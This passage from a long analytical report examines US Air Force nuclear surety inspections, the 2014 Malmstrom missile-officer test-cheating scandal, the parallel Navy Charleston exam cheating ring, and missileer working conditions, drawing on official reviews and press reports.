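| December 2009 | All three missile wings | Passed limited inspections without notice |
| August 2013 | Missile wing, Malmstrom | Failed |
| October 2013 | Missile wing, Malmstrom | Passed a limited reinspection with no errors |

After a perfect run of passes in fiscal years 2006 and 2007, every missile wing and the bomb wing at Minot failed a surety inspection in calendar year 2008. So many units are unlikely to have suddenly got worse. The U.S. Air Force's *Defense Nuclear Surety Inspection conducted at Minot* (2008) reports that more than 140 inspectors spent nearly ten days with the bomb wing. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that about 90 inspectors at Malmstrom had orders to "look deeper, look harder, and look longer," and that the wing's commander told his airmen the inspection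 was much tougher than any in the previous 15 years. The failures therefore support the suspicion that earlier inspectors had missed faults. The change in inspections also means that pass rates cannot be used to compare the force before and after 2008.

A failing grade was not a good measure of how bad a unit was. Sources told Wired magazine that F.E. Warren had failed over lapses in training and personnel qualification rules, but the wing stayed certified for its mission, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Missile Wing to Redo Inspection*. General Roger Burg, who commanded the missile force, told the airmen at Malmstrom that a single event could affect the score even if thousands of people worked flawlessly. After the failures at Kirtland, the responsible commander said, "Anything less than full compliance is not acceptable," according to the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety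 Inspection finds two wings unsatisfactory*.

AFGSC continued this approach. Its first commander, Lieutenant General Frank Klotz, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that inspections would be "a big part" of the command's business. A week after taking over the three missile wings in December 2009, the command sent inspectors to all of them without warning, and all three passed. These results are better evidence of the wings' everyday standards than results from scheduled inspections would be, though the inspectors covered less than in a full inspection.

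### What the Defense Science Board found in 2012

Welch's task force had already assessed the rebuilt force in 2010. It found that the Air Force had restored high standards but lacked enough staff and equipment, and that some of the new checks were doing more harm than good. It recommended dropping extra reinspections at the European bases unless a unit had failed or its results were getting worse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Defense Science Board*.

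For the follow-up, Welch and four other members visited bases and headquarters between August and December 2012, including all three missile wings, both B-52 wings, two bases in Europe and the main supply organizations. They found better morale than in 2010, more attention from senior leaders and some progress with staffing and equipment. Overall, they judged that the forces were performing the mission effectively.

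The task force was much less positive about the support airmen received. Maintenance crews struggled with worn-out test equipment and inaccurate manuals. One new manual on loading weapons contained 66 errors, and officials told the wing that reported them to submit 66 separate correction forms. The squadron added at Minot for the nuclear rotation was still waiting for its own maintenance building. The task force warned of a "high risk of failure" if the Air Force kept expecting people to make up for such shortages.

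It also recorded many complaints about inspections. AFGSC had reduced visits and was asking wings to inspect themselves, with outsiders checking their conclusions, but inspectors often came in larger groups. At one remote base in Europe, 60 inspectors examined a squadron of 135 people, and inside a crowded maintenance truck they outnumbered the workers three to one. Some of the inspectors were there to learn the job, so the squadron was also training them.

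Wings used some of the time they gained to hold more exercises. Squadrons rehearsed for a wing exercise, which was itself a rehearsal for the outside inspection. Senior sergeants and officers supervised tasks that a junior sergeant should have run, because they felt the unit could not risk a mistake. Inspectors of the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) at one base reported a major fault because stickers on files measured 1.5 inches instead of 2. Some commanders and airmen said that trying to follow even most of the Air Force's instructions would leave them no time for their basic mission.

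The pursuit of zero risk could make the work more dangerous. In Europe, the Air Force banned the use of a hoist in its weapons maintenance trucks because the bolts were slightly too short, though they had caused no problems in 22 years. Without the hoist, crews had to move bombs with a forklift and lift 200-pound tail sections by hand, which the task force considered far riskier. The Air Force resolved the issue before the task force's report came out.

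### The warning signs of 2013

Problems appeared among the missileers soon after the follow-up was finished. Launch officers at Minot did poorly in an inspection in March 2013, and in April the wing took 19 of them off alert duty. Burns's *Cheating nuclear force described as 'thoroughly professional' in 2013* (2014) reports that an officer there wrote that the unit was suffering from "rot." In August, AFGSC's commander revealed that Malmstrom's missile wing had failed its surety inspection, according to Roll Call's *Nuclear “Surety” Inspection Failure at USAF Site* (2013).

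In October the press learned that two launch officers at Malmstrom had broken the safety rules for the blast door, which seals a launch control center. Minot had reported a similar violation that year. An AFGSC spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that crews stood more than 16,000 alerts a year and that these were the only two cases. But his count covered only discovered violations, and missileers on alert usually have nobody watching them except each other.

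Welch's task force had finished its visits in December 2012, so it could not have known about these events. Its report devoted long passages to maintenance, supply, staffing and the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), but none to how missileers trained or how their commanders tested them. A spokeswoman for General Mark Welsh, who had succeeded Schwartz as chief of staff, later told Burns that Welsh had understood the report to be mainly about organization rather than personnel and attitudes.

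This explanation is only partly convincing. The Pentagon had asked the task force to consider "Airman Attitudes & Behaviors," and Welch's group did make judgments about discipline and morale. Its method was probably a bigger limitation. The members relied heavily on discussions during visits, and they left out unconfirmed impressions unless people raised them repeatedly. That was a reasonable way to filter out gossip, but the group could easily miss rule-breaking that officers had little reason to admit to a retired chief of staff.

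Air Force leaders also read the report too optimistically. After Welch briefed him, Welsh wrote to other generals that he had heard nothing to suggest "a larger, hidden problem in this area." Yet Welsh already knew of worrying behavior in the missile force, including high rates of spouse abuse. In the fall of 2012, he had asked the force's commander, Major General Michael Carey, to deal with it. The Air Force fired Carey a year later over his conduct on an official trip to Russia.

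Malmstrom's wing passed its reinspection that same October without an error. Its commander, Colonel Robert Stanley, said the wing had come "with something to prove." It had two months to prepare, so the score mainly reflected what its people could do when they knew inspectors were coming. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missileers in the same wing had been cheating on their monthly tests.

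## What happened in the Malmstrom test cheating?

On January 15, 2014, the Air Force announced that 34 missile launch officers at Malmstrom had shared answers to a monthly proficiency test, or had known about the sharing and kept quiet. By late March investigators had looked into 100 officers, in a crew force of about 190, and found signs of cheating as early as November 2011. The cheating was therefore going on during the Defense Science Board's visits in 2012 and the wing's perfect reinspection in October 2013.

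### From a drug inquiry to 92 officers

In August 2013 the Air Force Office of Special Investigations began a drug inquiry at Edwards Air Force Base in California, according to the Flathead Beacon. On two airmen's phones, agents found messages to or from 11 officers elsewhere about ecstasy and other drugs. Two of the 11 were at Malmstrom, according to the Associated Press' *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*. When agents examined the phones of missileers there, they found test answers.

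General Mark Welsh, the Air Force chief of staff, explained the figure of 34 at the first briefing (Department of Defense, 2014). One officer had sent answers to 16 others. When the Air Force then questioned every missileer at Malmstrom, 17 more admitted they at least knew about the shared material.

By January 30 the number of missileers implicated had reached 92, almost half the wing's total, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *92 missileers implicated in cheating scandal*. The Air Force took all 92 off alert duty. Their colleagues went from eight alerts a month to ten, and qualified officers with desk jobs helped cover the alerts.

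Officials first thought the cheating had happened in August and September 2013. After examining more phones, they widened the period to November 2011 through November 2013. The investigators acknowledged that they might never have found the cheating without the drug inquiry, according to Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*.

### How the answers moved

Missileers took three written tests a month, each with about 30 questions. According to ClearanceJobs, the tests covered the weapon system, codes, and emergency war orders (the top-secret instructions for using the missiles). The cheating involved the war orders tests, according to *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (Burns, 2014). An officer could miss three questions on a 30-question test and still pass. Anyone who failed had to retrain and pass a new test before standing alert again.

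Each wing wrote its own tests, and officers took them on different days. Former missileers said in The Week's *The Air Force still doesn't get it* that those who tested early in the month could pass tips to the rest. Instructors sometimes made clear what a test would focus on. One of the former missileers said that most missileers did not ask for actual answers and that some refused to discuss the tests at all.

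Phones made sharing much easier, and officers could have them in the testing areas. Test material circulated as text messages and pictures, including a photograph of a classified answer. In the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded Air Force Global Strike Command (AFGSC), described four junior officers at the center of the ring, whom investigators called "the librarians."

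Three of the four were also under investigation for drugs. Wilson said that if the Air Force had removed these officers, the cheating would probably never have happened. This claim is hard to establish, because all four had hired lawyers and the investigators could not interview them. The four officers' role may explain how the answers reached so many people, but not why so many people accepted them. Fujii-Takamoto (2016), in *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force*, made a similar objection, pointing to the dozens of other officers involved.

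### Cheating and keeping quiet

The Air Force counted officers as involved if they had sent, received or asked for test material, or had known about the cheating and not reported it. Some had cheated once and others perhaps many times. At the end of January, Wilson thought about 40 of the 92 had taken part directly, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing in the Pentagon Briefing Room by Secretary James* (2014).

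Keeping quiet about the cheating was also an offense, because the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) required missileers to report anything that might disqualify someone from nuclear duty. Investigators upheld allegations that included dereliction of duty and conduct unbecoming an officer.

Dozens of missileers knew of a breach and none reported it. For surety, their silence was at least as worrying as the cheating. A test score affects one officer's record, but the two-person rule works only if each officer is willing to challenge the other. Deborah Lee James, the new Air Force secretary, said that one person speaking up could have changed the outcome. Colonel Robert Stanley, the wing commander, blamed peer pressure and "the fear of being an outcast" in a letter published by the Flathead Beacon.

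### The Holmes investigation

On January 27, Wilson appointed Lieutenant General Mike Holmes to lead a commander-directed investigation, an inquiry that a commander orders into his own organization. Holmes was vice commander of Air Education and Training Command, which runs Air Force schools. He had about 30 days to judge the individual cases and examine training, testing and leadership across the missile force.

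His team visited the three missile bases and Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, where new missileers train. It interviewed commanders, held focus groups with crew commanders and their deputies, and surveyed missileers. For its analysis, it used psychologist James Reason's model of human error, in which the causes of an accident can lie in supervision and organization as well as in the person who made the mistake.

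The investigators concluded that young officers were getting conflicting messages. Leaders pressured them to score highly "while tacitly condoning" efforts by crew commanders and test supervisors to "take care of" junior colleagues. In the investigators' view, this blurred the line between acceptable help and cheating. Neither AFGSC nor Twentieth Air Force had taught clear rules about which kinds of help were allowed.

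The tests made this confusion worse. A crew commander and a new deputy faced the same questions regardless of experience, and commanders felt pressure to help. The two were supposed to work as a team on alert but alone in the classroom.

Senior leaders also took each test as a group beforehand to check that it was fair, but some missileers thought the leaders were helping one another. Leaders rarely watched classroom sessions, where the rules were unclear, because they thought they would disrupt them and preferred to observe crews in the simulator.

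How much the commanders knew is uncertain. In the investigators' survey, 60.2 percent of respondents agreed to some extent that squadron leaders were aware of improper behavior, and another 10.4 percent chose not to answer. One missileer said leadership "pretends that cheating is not happening." Yet the investigators concluded that no commander had taken part in or known about the specific forms of cheating at Malmstrom.

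These findings are compatible if commanders tolerated informal help without knowing about the text messages. The survey is good evidence that missileers thought their leaders would ignore cheating, but weaker evidence of what the leaders knew. Missileers answered it after the scandal had become public, when some had reason to shift blame to their superiors.

The confusion began at the Vandenberg training school, before officers reached their first base. Focus groups there revealed that instructors had "conditioned some students to expect help on tests" at the missile wings, and to expect pressure for perfect scores. The finding applies to only some students, and one focus group had just 15 trainees, but it matters because the school supplied officers to all three wings.

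Holmes had a reason to be lenient toward the school because his own command ran it. His team reported no faults in the 100-day course itself. Its finding about the instructors is more believable because that finding embarrassed his command.

The investigators also considered whether officers had learned to cheat before they joined the Air Force. The officers involved had come from the Air Force Academy, university training programs and Officer Training School, and the investigators found no conclusive evidence that honor training at any of them had failed.

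### Was it only Malmstrom?

Wilson said investigators had found no evidence of cheating at Minot or F.E. Warren. Several reporters doubted that those wings were free of cheating, since officials called the underlying problems systemic.

The search outside Malmstrom was much less thorough. Investigators spoke to leaders and focus groups, and the Air Force asked every missileer about compromised tests. Nobody at the other bases admitted anything, but nobody at Malmstrom had come forward either until agents had the phone messages. The 17 who then confessed knew the Air Force had evidence.

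Wilson said his investigators would have followed up on any message linking a Malmstrom phone to another base. But each wing used different questions, so officers at Minot would have had little use for Malmstrom's answers. Separate cheating at Minot could easily have left no trace on Malmstrom's phones.

The evidence is mixed on whether the cheating was confined to Malmstrom. In the survey, missileers there had significantly less confidence (in the statistical sense) in the honesty and fairness of their tests than those at other bases, though the publicity may have made them more willing to admit problems. Focus groups found similar attitudes to testing at the other bases. According to the Associated Press (2014), Air Force documents also contained hints of a possible exam-cheating problem at Minot many months before the scandal. The investigation established that many officers cheated at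 Malmstrom but could not rule out cheating elsewhere.

### How many officers were involved?

Published totals differ because the number of cases changed and because officials and journalists counted different groups.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 34 | Officers implicated by January 15: one sender, 16 recipients and 17 who admitted at least knowing |
| 92 | Officers implicated by January 30 |
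| 98 | Cases known when Holmes's team did its work |
| 79 | Officers against whom the team upheld allegations |
| 89 | Those 79 plus ten whose cases the criminal investigators kept |
| 100 | Officers investigated by March 27 |
| 91 | Either the cases left to commanders or all the officers not cleared |
| 82 | Officers not cleared whose cases were left to commanders |

Holmes's team reviewed 88 of the 98 cases. It upheld 79 and cleared nine officers. After it finished, the total rose to 100, and the number of cases with the criminal investigators fell from ten to nine. Eight of those nine concerned the mishandling of classified information. The number facing discipline from their commanders was therefore

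100 − 9 cleared − 9 with the criminal investigators = 82.

This is three more than 79 because commanders had become responsible for three more cases since the team's review.

The figure of 91 is the most confusing. Wilson used it for the cases under commanders' authority, including the nine officers who had been cleared. The Associated Press used it for everyone except those nine, including the cases still with the criminal investigators. The totals match only because there were also nine of these cases.

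The safest figure for proven involvement is 79, about 42 percent of Malmstrom's 190 missileers. It includes both people who cheated and people who only knew about the cheating.

### Who was punished

On March 27, 2014, Major General Jack Weinstein, the head of Twentieth Air Force, removed nine leaders at Malmstrom. The military news service DVIDS lists their posts:

- the commander and deputy commander of the operations group, which supervised the missile squadrons;
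- the commanders of the three missile squadrons and of the support squadron that gave the tests;
- the directors of operations of one missile squadron and the support squadron;
- the operations group's standardization and evaluation officer.

Weinstein removed the officers for failing to oversee their crews. None had taken part in the cheating. They received administrative penalties, such as letters of reprimand, and could stay in the Air Force. Stanley, who had been nominated for brigadier general days before the scandal broke, resigned his command and retired.

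A reporter asked whether the Air Force was also punishing these leaders for micromanaging, which Holmes's team had criticized. Wilson answered that a squadron commander should know what is going on without directing everyone's daily work. That distinction is fair, because leaders at Malmstrom had apparently controlled small decisions closely and still missed a two-year cheating ring.

Nobody above the wing was punished, although the investigators had also found fault with AFGSC and Twentieth Air Force. Carey, who had led Twentieth Air Force for much of the period, had already lost that post over his trip to Russia. AFGSC's previous commander had moved up to deputy commander of U.S. Strategic Command. Raaberg had likewise placed the blame for the Minot flight no higher than the wings.

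Most of the junior officers kept their careers, at least at first. By June 2014, about two-thirds of those involved were back on alert or retraining, according to the Flathead Beacon's *Most Malmstrom Airmen Return to Alert Duty* (2014). Lowther, a member of Holmes's team, reported in *A year later* (2015) that 16 officers had lost pay and received a reprimand through nonjudicial punishment, which a commander can impose without a trial. Most others received milder administrative penalties. One had left the Air Force before it could act, and four cases were still open.

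The drug cases ended more severely. By August 2015 the Air Force had dismissed all three Malmstrom officers charged in them, according to *Third Officer Dismissed from Air Force in Drug Case* (Tabish, 2015). Agents had also investigated one of the three for cheating, but prosecutors never charged her with it, according to *Malmstrom officer found guilty of drug use* (Air Force Times, 2015).

### Could the crews still do their jobs?

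James and Welsh insisted from the start that the cheating was a failure of integrity by some officers and had not weakened the nuclear mission. Their main evidence was a new test, written by a higher headquarters and given without notice to nearly 500 missileers at all three wings. The final pass rate was 95.5 percent, with 22 failures.

The retest took at least two days, so in theory early takers could again have helped later ones. The results give no sign of this. On the first day 277 missileers took the test and 11 failed, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing* (2014). That leaves 11 failures among roughly 220 others:

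- First day: 11/277 ≈ 4 percent failed.
- Later: 11/220 = 5 percent failed.

The officials did not publish separate results for the implicated officers. But even if all 22 failures were among the 92 officers then under suspicion, and all 92 took the test, the failure rate in that group would have been

22/92 ≈ 24 percent.

At least three-quarters of them would still have passed. This supports Wilson's claim that most did not need to cheat to pass, but not his broader claim that none needed to.

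The overall pass rate was also close to the historical average. This suggests that officers had the basic knowledge, but it is little help in measuring the effect of the cheating, because officers were trying to raise passing scores to perfect ones. A comparison of perfect scores before and after the discovery would have been more useful, but officials did not offer one at their briefings.

The simulator provided better evidence of practical skill. Every month, two instructors watched each missileer carry out the procedures covered by the written tests. Welsh argued that nobody could hide incompetence there. Former missileers who criticized the testing system agreed, telling WRVO (2014) that crews performed correctly in the simulator without cheating. One of them had little reason to defend the Air Force, since he had left partly because he was tired of having to cheat to get ahead.

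Officials also pointed to inspections. In January 2014 inspectors rated Minot's missile wing outstanding in two areas and excellent in six, and found no errors in 12 simulator evaluations. Malmstrom had earned an "excellent" in a readiness inspection in November 2013. These results are evidence that crews could follow launch procedures under observation, but Malmstrom earned its rating while the cheating was still going on.

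At the January 30 briefing, David Martin of CBS asked James "what's the point of the test?" if widespread cheating had no effect on safety or operations. She replied that the tests had become too important to officers' careers, and mentioned the extra alerts that other missileers now had to stand. Neither point explained what the monthly test had been measuring. The Air Force had good evidence from the simulator and the retest that most missileers knew their jobs, but the monthly scores that commanders had been using to compare officers were no longer reliable.

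## Did demands for perfection cause the cheating?

Most of the Malmstrom officers who cheated could probably have passed their tests honestly, but their leaders had come to expect perfect scores. Pressure for perfection explains much of why officers wanted the answers. It explains less well how they got them, why nobody reported the cheating, or why others under the same pressure stayed honest.

### How 90 percent became 100

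The case against perfectionism comes mainly from the Department of Defense (2014) review that Larry Welch and John Harvey, a retired admiral, led for Hagel. They argued that tests meant to check whether people could do their jobs had come to decide their careers.

In the missile force, commanders used test scores to judge who should advance, and an officer who became an instructor stood two alerts a month instead of eight. When nearly everyone passes, passing doesn't distinguish anyone, so the working standard rises from the passing score of 90 percent to 100. Commanders then learn little about competence from the scores, because the officers they are comparing all know enough to pass. Once officers decide that a score matters only to their careers, falsifying it seems harmless. It also feels normal if their colleagues already share answers.

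An illustration with made-up numbers shows how far apart the two standards are. Suppose an officer knows 97 percent of the material, and so has a 97 percent chance of answering each of 30 questions correctly. The officer passes with up to three mistakes:

- Chance of passing: 0.401 + 0.372 + 0.167 + 0.048 ≈ 99 percent (for zero, one, two and three mistakes).
- Chance of a perfect score: 0.97³⁰ ≈ 40 percent.
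- Chance of twelve perfect scores in a row: 0.97³⁶⁰ ≈ 2 in 100,000.

The same officer has about an 87 percent chance of passing all twelve tests. An officer would need to know about 99.8 percent of the material to have an even chance of twelve perfect scores. Real missileers could do better than these estimates because instructors sometimes hinted at what a test would cover. Even so, a commander who expects perfect scores every month will mostly reward luck, coaching or cheating.

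When sailors studied harder and more of them passed, examiners could respond by making the exams harder and less relevant. Navy reactor operators told Welch and Harvey that if too many sailors passed, outside organizations would conclude that the exams were not rigorous. Examiners therefore added obscure questions and asked sailors to recite checklists that nobody should follow from memory on watch. The reviewers found similar problems in the Air Force, though they relied on interviews and published no scores.

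There is also some evidence that sharing answers had become normal at Malmstrom. Tony Carr, a retired Air Force officer, pointed out that three-quarters of the accused were lieutenants, who were "probably not pioneers," according to the Associated Press. One missileer told investigators that the squadron's leaders were "just another generation of cheaters." If Carr and the missileer were right, the cheating began before 2011, the earliest year for which investigators could document it.

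### "Inspection is the mission"

Welch and Harvey believed that the trouble with testing was part of a wider demand for "micro-perfection." They accepted that nuclear work needs very high standards, but objected that leaders demanded zero mistakes in every task, including paperwork, mainly to avoid outside criticism. After each failure, headquarters added procedures to make sure it never happened again, until wing and submarine commanders could not follow them all.

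Inspections enforced these demands. In 2013 the missile wing at Minot went through 32 inspections and similar events, which occupied more than 100 days of the year and took 293 days of work from squadron commanders and more senior leaders. At the Navy's missile facility in Bangor, Washington, the maintenance unit recorded 100 inspections by outside agencies in a year. It had just been through five consecutive weeks of inspections when the reviewers arrived. A senior sergeant said people spent more time "proving we are doing our job right" than doing it.

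The Minot total includes the wing's own rehearsals for outside inspections, so commanders had chosen some of this burden themselves. They had reason to be nervous, because one person's mistake, combined with one inspector's judgment, could fail a whole wing or submarine even when the error was not critical. Some inspectors marked a procedure wrong based on what they thought the instructions were meant to say, rather than what the instructions required.

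The Defense Science Board's *Independent Assessment of the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (2011), also from a task force under Welch, had warned the Air Force about this. It listed ten types of inspection or visit. Headquarters staff were supposed to use some visits to help units with problems the units had raised. In practice, the visitors chose what to examine and sent their findings to headquarters, and commanders had to respond as they would to an inspection. Several commanders thought headquarters used the visits to avoid the embarrassment of a unit failing.

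The board said this level of inspection had been right for the emergency after 2007 but was now encouraging an "unrealistic zero-risk mindset." It recommended returning to one surety inspection and one readiness inspection every 18 months. The 2013 figures from Minot suggest that the wing got little relief.

These numbers are good evidence of a heavy burden, but weaker evidence that inspections caused cheating. Minot's missile wing had the same burden, and investigators never established that its officers cheated, although they searched less thoroughly there than at Malmstrom. The reviewers also chose to record perceptions as well as facts, reasoning that people act on what they believe. That is reasonable in a study of culture, but it means much of their case rests on what frustrated people told them.

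### Personnel reliability on paper

The Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) provides stronger evidence that fear of inspectors changed behavior. According to the Defense Science Board's 2011 report, the Pentagon's guidance on the program had improved significantly since 2004, while Air Force practice had continued to deteriorate. By 2014 the Pentagon had dropped most of the extra demands from its directive, but Welch and Harvey found no commander who had told a unit to stop meeting them. Most commanders acknowledged that they kept the extra procedures as a defense against inspectors, not because they learned anything useful about people's fitness for duty.

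Air Force and Navy units widely suspended people from nuclear duty when they had an off-base medical or dental appointment, even for routine dental work, until they had reported back to military medical staff. Neither the Pentagon nor the services required this, but it applied to everyone from new recruits to wing commanders. A sprained ankle or a broken finger could also lead to a suspension. One medical official, who covered four nuclear sites, ordered a full review of every newcomer's records, even for people who had already been in the program elsewhere, which could keep a qualified person from working for six to eight weeks.

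Some conscientious people avoided medical care they needed because a suspension from duty would leave their team short. Others claimed stress to get out of alerts or guard duty, which troops called "playing the card." Both practices made it harder for commanders to know who was fit to handle weapons.

Inspectors also focused on the wrong danger. They spent their time on medical records, while commanders and program monitors worried much more about stress from work, family or money than about the effects of medicine. The reviewers gave no figures for how many people avoided doctors or invented stress, but their account shows that honest people may hide information when disclosing it has serious consequences, even if they have nothing to gain for themselves.

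### The Charleston cheating ring

The Navy discovered cheating at its Nuclear Power Training Unit in Charleston, South Carolina, in early February 2014, less than three weeks after the Air Force disclosed the Malmstrom case. The sailors involved were experienced enlisted instructors there, and none of them handled nuclear weapons.

The instructors cheated on the written exam for engineering watch supervisor, an advanced qualification for running a reactor plant. Sailors in the nuclear field needed it to become chief petty officers, and the chance to earn it was a major reason for taking a job at Charleston. Sailors moved their families there, and some bought houses. They routinely worked 12-hour days and then studied for the exam. The Navy had also allowed each instructor's student load to double, because the aging training reactors were often out of service and students were waiting up to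 a year for a place.

Sometime before 2007, someone took a master file of the exams and answers from a Navy computer, and investigators never found out who. *Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring* (Burns, 2014) reported that the file contained all 600 answers to the five versions of the exam. Sailors called the material the "Pencil Files" and shared it by personal email, compact disc and thumb drive. They also told one another a "Pencil Number," which identified the version a candidate would get. The Navy used the five versions in a predictable order and had barely changed the questions since 2004, although its own rules required frequent changes.

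A senior electronics technician finally reported the ring. Admiral John Richardson, the head of the Navy's reactor program, said at first that the sailor "recognized that this was wrong," according to Military Times' *Navy probing alleged cheating on nuke reactor work* (2014). Investigators later concluded that news of the Malmstrom case had made the technician more worried about getting caught, and that this worry had outweighed the influence of his peers. He may have had both motives.

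His hesitation was much like the silence at Malmstrom. *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation* (Bradley, 2014) reported that he told investigators he had held back at first because he thought so many people were involved. Seven others who knew about the cheating said they had feared repercussions for speaking up.

The Navy initially said it was investigating about 30 of the unit's 150 watch-standers (Garamone, 2014, *Navy Probes Cheating Allegations at Nuke Reactor School*). The number of suspects later rose to 78.

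| Outcome by August 2014 | Sailors |
|---|---|
| Removed from the nuclear program and facing discharge from the Navy | 34 |
| Punishment suspended because of minimal involvement | 2 |
| Still under criminal investigation as suspected ringleaders | 10 |
| Cleared by Richardson | 32 |
| Total | 78 |

The Navy punished the sailors more harshly than the Air Force punished the missileers, most of whom at first kept their careers, but it was much more lenient with the sailors' superiors. Richardson gave one officer a verbal warning for poor oversight of the exams, whereas the Air Force had removed nine leaders at Malmstrom. Navy investigators found that commanders had not known about the cheating or deliberately ignored it. But the investigators had concentrated on the accused sailors, and Welch and Harvey criticized them for not asking whether the organization and its leaders had contributed.

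### Why a strong owner did not prevent it

The Navy's reactor program had the mission ownership that the Air Force lacked, with a four-star admiral responsible for training and reactor oversight. In 2008 that admiral was Kirkland Donald, whose report on the Taiwan shipment criticized the Air Force for failing to look for its own faults. The Charleston cheating ring was already operating in his program. There is no sign that he knew about it, and his criticism was well founded. But the case shows that a senior leader with clear responsibility for a mission can still have unreliable information about it.

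The Charleston case therefore supports Welch and Harvey's claim that the two services shared a problem with testing, separate from the Air Force's weak leadership. It gives less support to the idea that a demand for perfect scores caused the cheating. The reviewers thought people in both places badly wanted high marks, but the Charleston instructors most needed the qualification. An exam with an ordinary passing score can still tempt people to cheat if a promotion and a family's plans depend on it.

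The ring also depended on opportunity. Charleston had two training ships, and investigators found cheating only on the one where the stolen file circulated. Instructors on the other ship presumably faced similar hours and career pressure, but the file apparently never reached them. Richardson thought the ring had escaped notice for so long partly because it was confined to one ship. Many of the accused told him they had seen little risk of getting caught.

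Even if all ten suspected ringleaders were guilty, the Navy's final count was only 46 people among about 300 instructors:

46/300 ≈ 15 percent.

At Malmstrom, investigators upheld allegations against about 42 percent of the missileers, including some who had only known about the cheating. The rest, more than half the crew force, worked under the same commanders and took the same tests. Some of them may have cheated undetected, but if pressure made cheating unavoidable, it is hard to explain why so many apparently didn't cheat.

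Pressure still helps explain the cheating because it gives many people a reason to cheat. Access to answers and the behavior of friends then affect which of them do. The Navy's investigators reached a similar conclusion and recommended measures to reduce the motive for cheating, along with better exam security and stronger personal integrity. Relying on integrity alone would require every person to resist temptation every month for years.

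### False reports in the Army

Pressure of this kind also existed outside nuclear work. In *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Wong and Gerras, both retired Army officers working at the Army War College, described how officers throughout the US Army reported doing things they had not done. They mentioned the Malmstrom and Charleston cases as signs of a wider ethical problem in the military.

A 2002 US Army War College study found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days, so even a commander who used every day fully would fall 41 days short. Reporting the shortfall was seldom an option, so commanders decided which tasks to do properly and which only to report as done.

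Wong and Gerras talked with scores of officers, who typically began by insisting that they never lied. After about 20 minutes, many spoke of "fudging" or "checking the box" and gave examples. One captain said that a nine-man squad would choose its smartest soldier to take an online course nine times, so that everyone had a certificate. Another had reported for months that 90 percent of his unit's vehicles were ready, though he knew they would break down if anyone tried to move them. Staff officers at the Pentagon said they knew the figures they received were unreliable, and some had sent in false ones in earlier jobs.

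The two researchers attributed this to ethical fading, in which people stop seeing a decision as a moral one. An officer may feel uneasy the first time he signs for a counseling session that never took place, but by the fiftieth form he is just signing to get through the day. It is also easier to tick a false box on a screen than to lie to a commander's face. Text messages may have made answer-sharing at Malmstrom feel similarly trivial, though nobody tested this.

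The Army evidence shows how routine falsification can become, but it has limits as an explanation of the test cheating. The researchers did not survey a representative sample, so they could not say how common false reporting was. *Lying to Ourselves, Part Three* also acknowledges that false reporting may always have existed in the Army and in most large bureaucracies. Army officers faced demands that nobody could have met, whereas a missileer could honestly meet the official standard of 90 percent if he accepted an ordinary score and some harm to his career. That makes cheating on the tests harder to excuse than filing a false training report.

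### Why the 2008 panels had asked for strictness

Six years before he condemned micro-perfection, Welch had urged the Air Force to become stricter. In his report on the Minot flight, he asked it to keep enough qualified people in nuclear jobs to sustain a "no defects" culture. Later that year, in the Defense Science Board's *Nuclear Weapons Inspections for the Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2008), his task force called for readiness inspections twice as often. It also wanted more detailed manuals, because it thought the Air Force should tell nuclear crews how to do a task as well as what to achieve.

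He had good reasons. No surety inspector had questioned the loss of signed custody transfers for bomber weapons. Between September 2007 and April 2008, when inspectors should have been most alert, they passed units in 20 of 21 inspections, though Pentagon inspectors who took part thought five of the units were unsatisfactory. The six warheads had left Minot when inspectors were asking too little, so going back to easy inspections could not be the answer to the cheating.

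Welch did not disown this advice later. His 2014 review with Harvey harshly criticized inspections but still called the reforms after Minot and Taiwan "appropriate and necessary."

Some of the apparent contradiction comes from how the Air Force carried out the earlier advice. In 2008 the Defense Science Board said that outside inspections could not replace a commander's own checks, and that something was wrong if senior commanders learned about their units mainly from inspectors. Its call for a "no defects" culture was also part of a recommendation about staffing, but the Air Force imposed the standard without supplying enough experienced people to meet it. By 2014, units that looked fully staffed on paper could be badly short of experience. The reviewers described one with 40 percent of its authorized experienced technicians and 140 percent of its authorized apprentices.

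Welch and Harvey wanted commanders to trust qualified people with more decisions and to stop treating small errors like large ones. That is hard to reconcile with the Minot flight, which happened partly because airmen decided for themselves which checks mattered, when even the paper signs on the pylons turned out to be important.

Leaders can reduce this conflict by deciding beforehand which steps protect the weapon and allowing no exceptions to those. One such step is checking a missile's payload, whatever the crew expects to find. Officers don't need a perfect score on a monthly written test, because one who misses two questions out of 30 can learn the answers before the next alert.

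## Did low prestige and poor working conditions cause the failures?

Many missileers disliked their job, which meant long shifts in shabby launch centers, uncertain prospects and little recognition from the rest of the Air Force. Lowther, who helped investigate the cheating at Malmstrom, argued that mistakes and deliberate rule-breaking became more common once missileers felt undervalued and stuck in a dead-end career. There is good evidence that they felt this way, but much less evidence that these feelings caused the failures.

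### A month on the missile crew

A missileer typically stood eight alerts a month. On the morning of an alert, crews met on base for briefings on the weather, maintenance and possible threats. They then drove between 30 minutes and three hours to their launch control centers, or longer in snow. According to Lowther, many of their vehicles had more than 200,000 miles on them.

Each two-officer crew took an elevator underground, relieved the previous crew and closed the blast door for a 24-hour shift. They monitored ten missiles and responded to alarms and exercises. Only one officer could sleep at a time, and some tasks required both to be awake. The crew stayed longer if bad weather delayed their replacements.

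Researchers at RAND, a research organization that the Air Force funds, described this routine in a study of stress in the missile force. Hardison, Rhodes and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying Key Workplace Stressors Affecting Twentieth Air Force*, estimated that each alert took about 32 hours, including the briefings and the drive. Eight alerts therefore took

8 × 32 = 256 hours a month,

compared with about 173 hours for someone who works a 40-hour week. Some of that time was sleep, but missileers also had to fit in three classroom sessions, their written tests and a simulator check on other days.

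The launch centers still used components from the 1960s. Lowther wrote that nobody had thoroughly cleaned the centers since they were built and that they often smelled "like a musty attic." Some repairs had been pending for ten years.

### Doing well in order to leave

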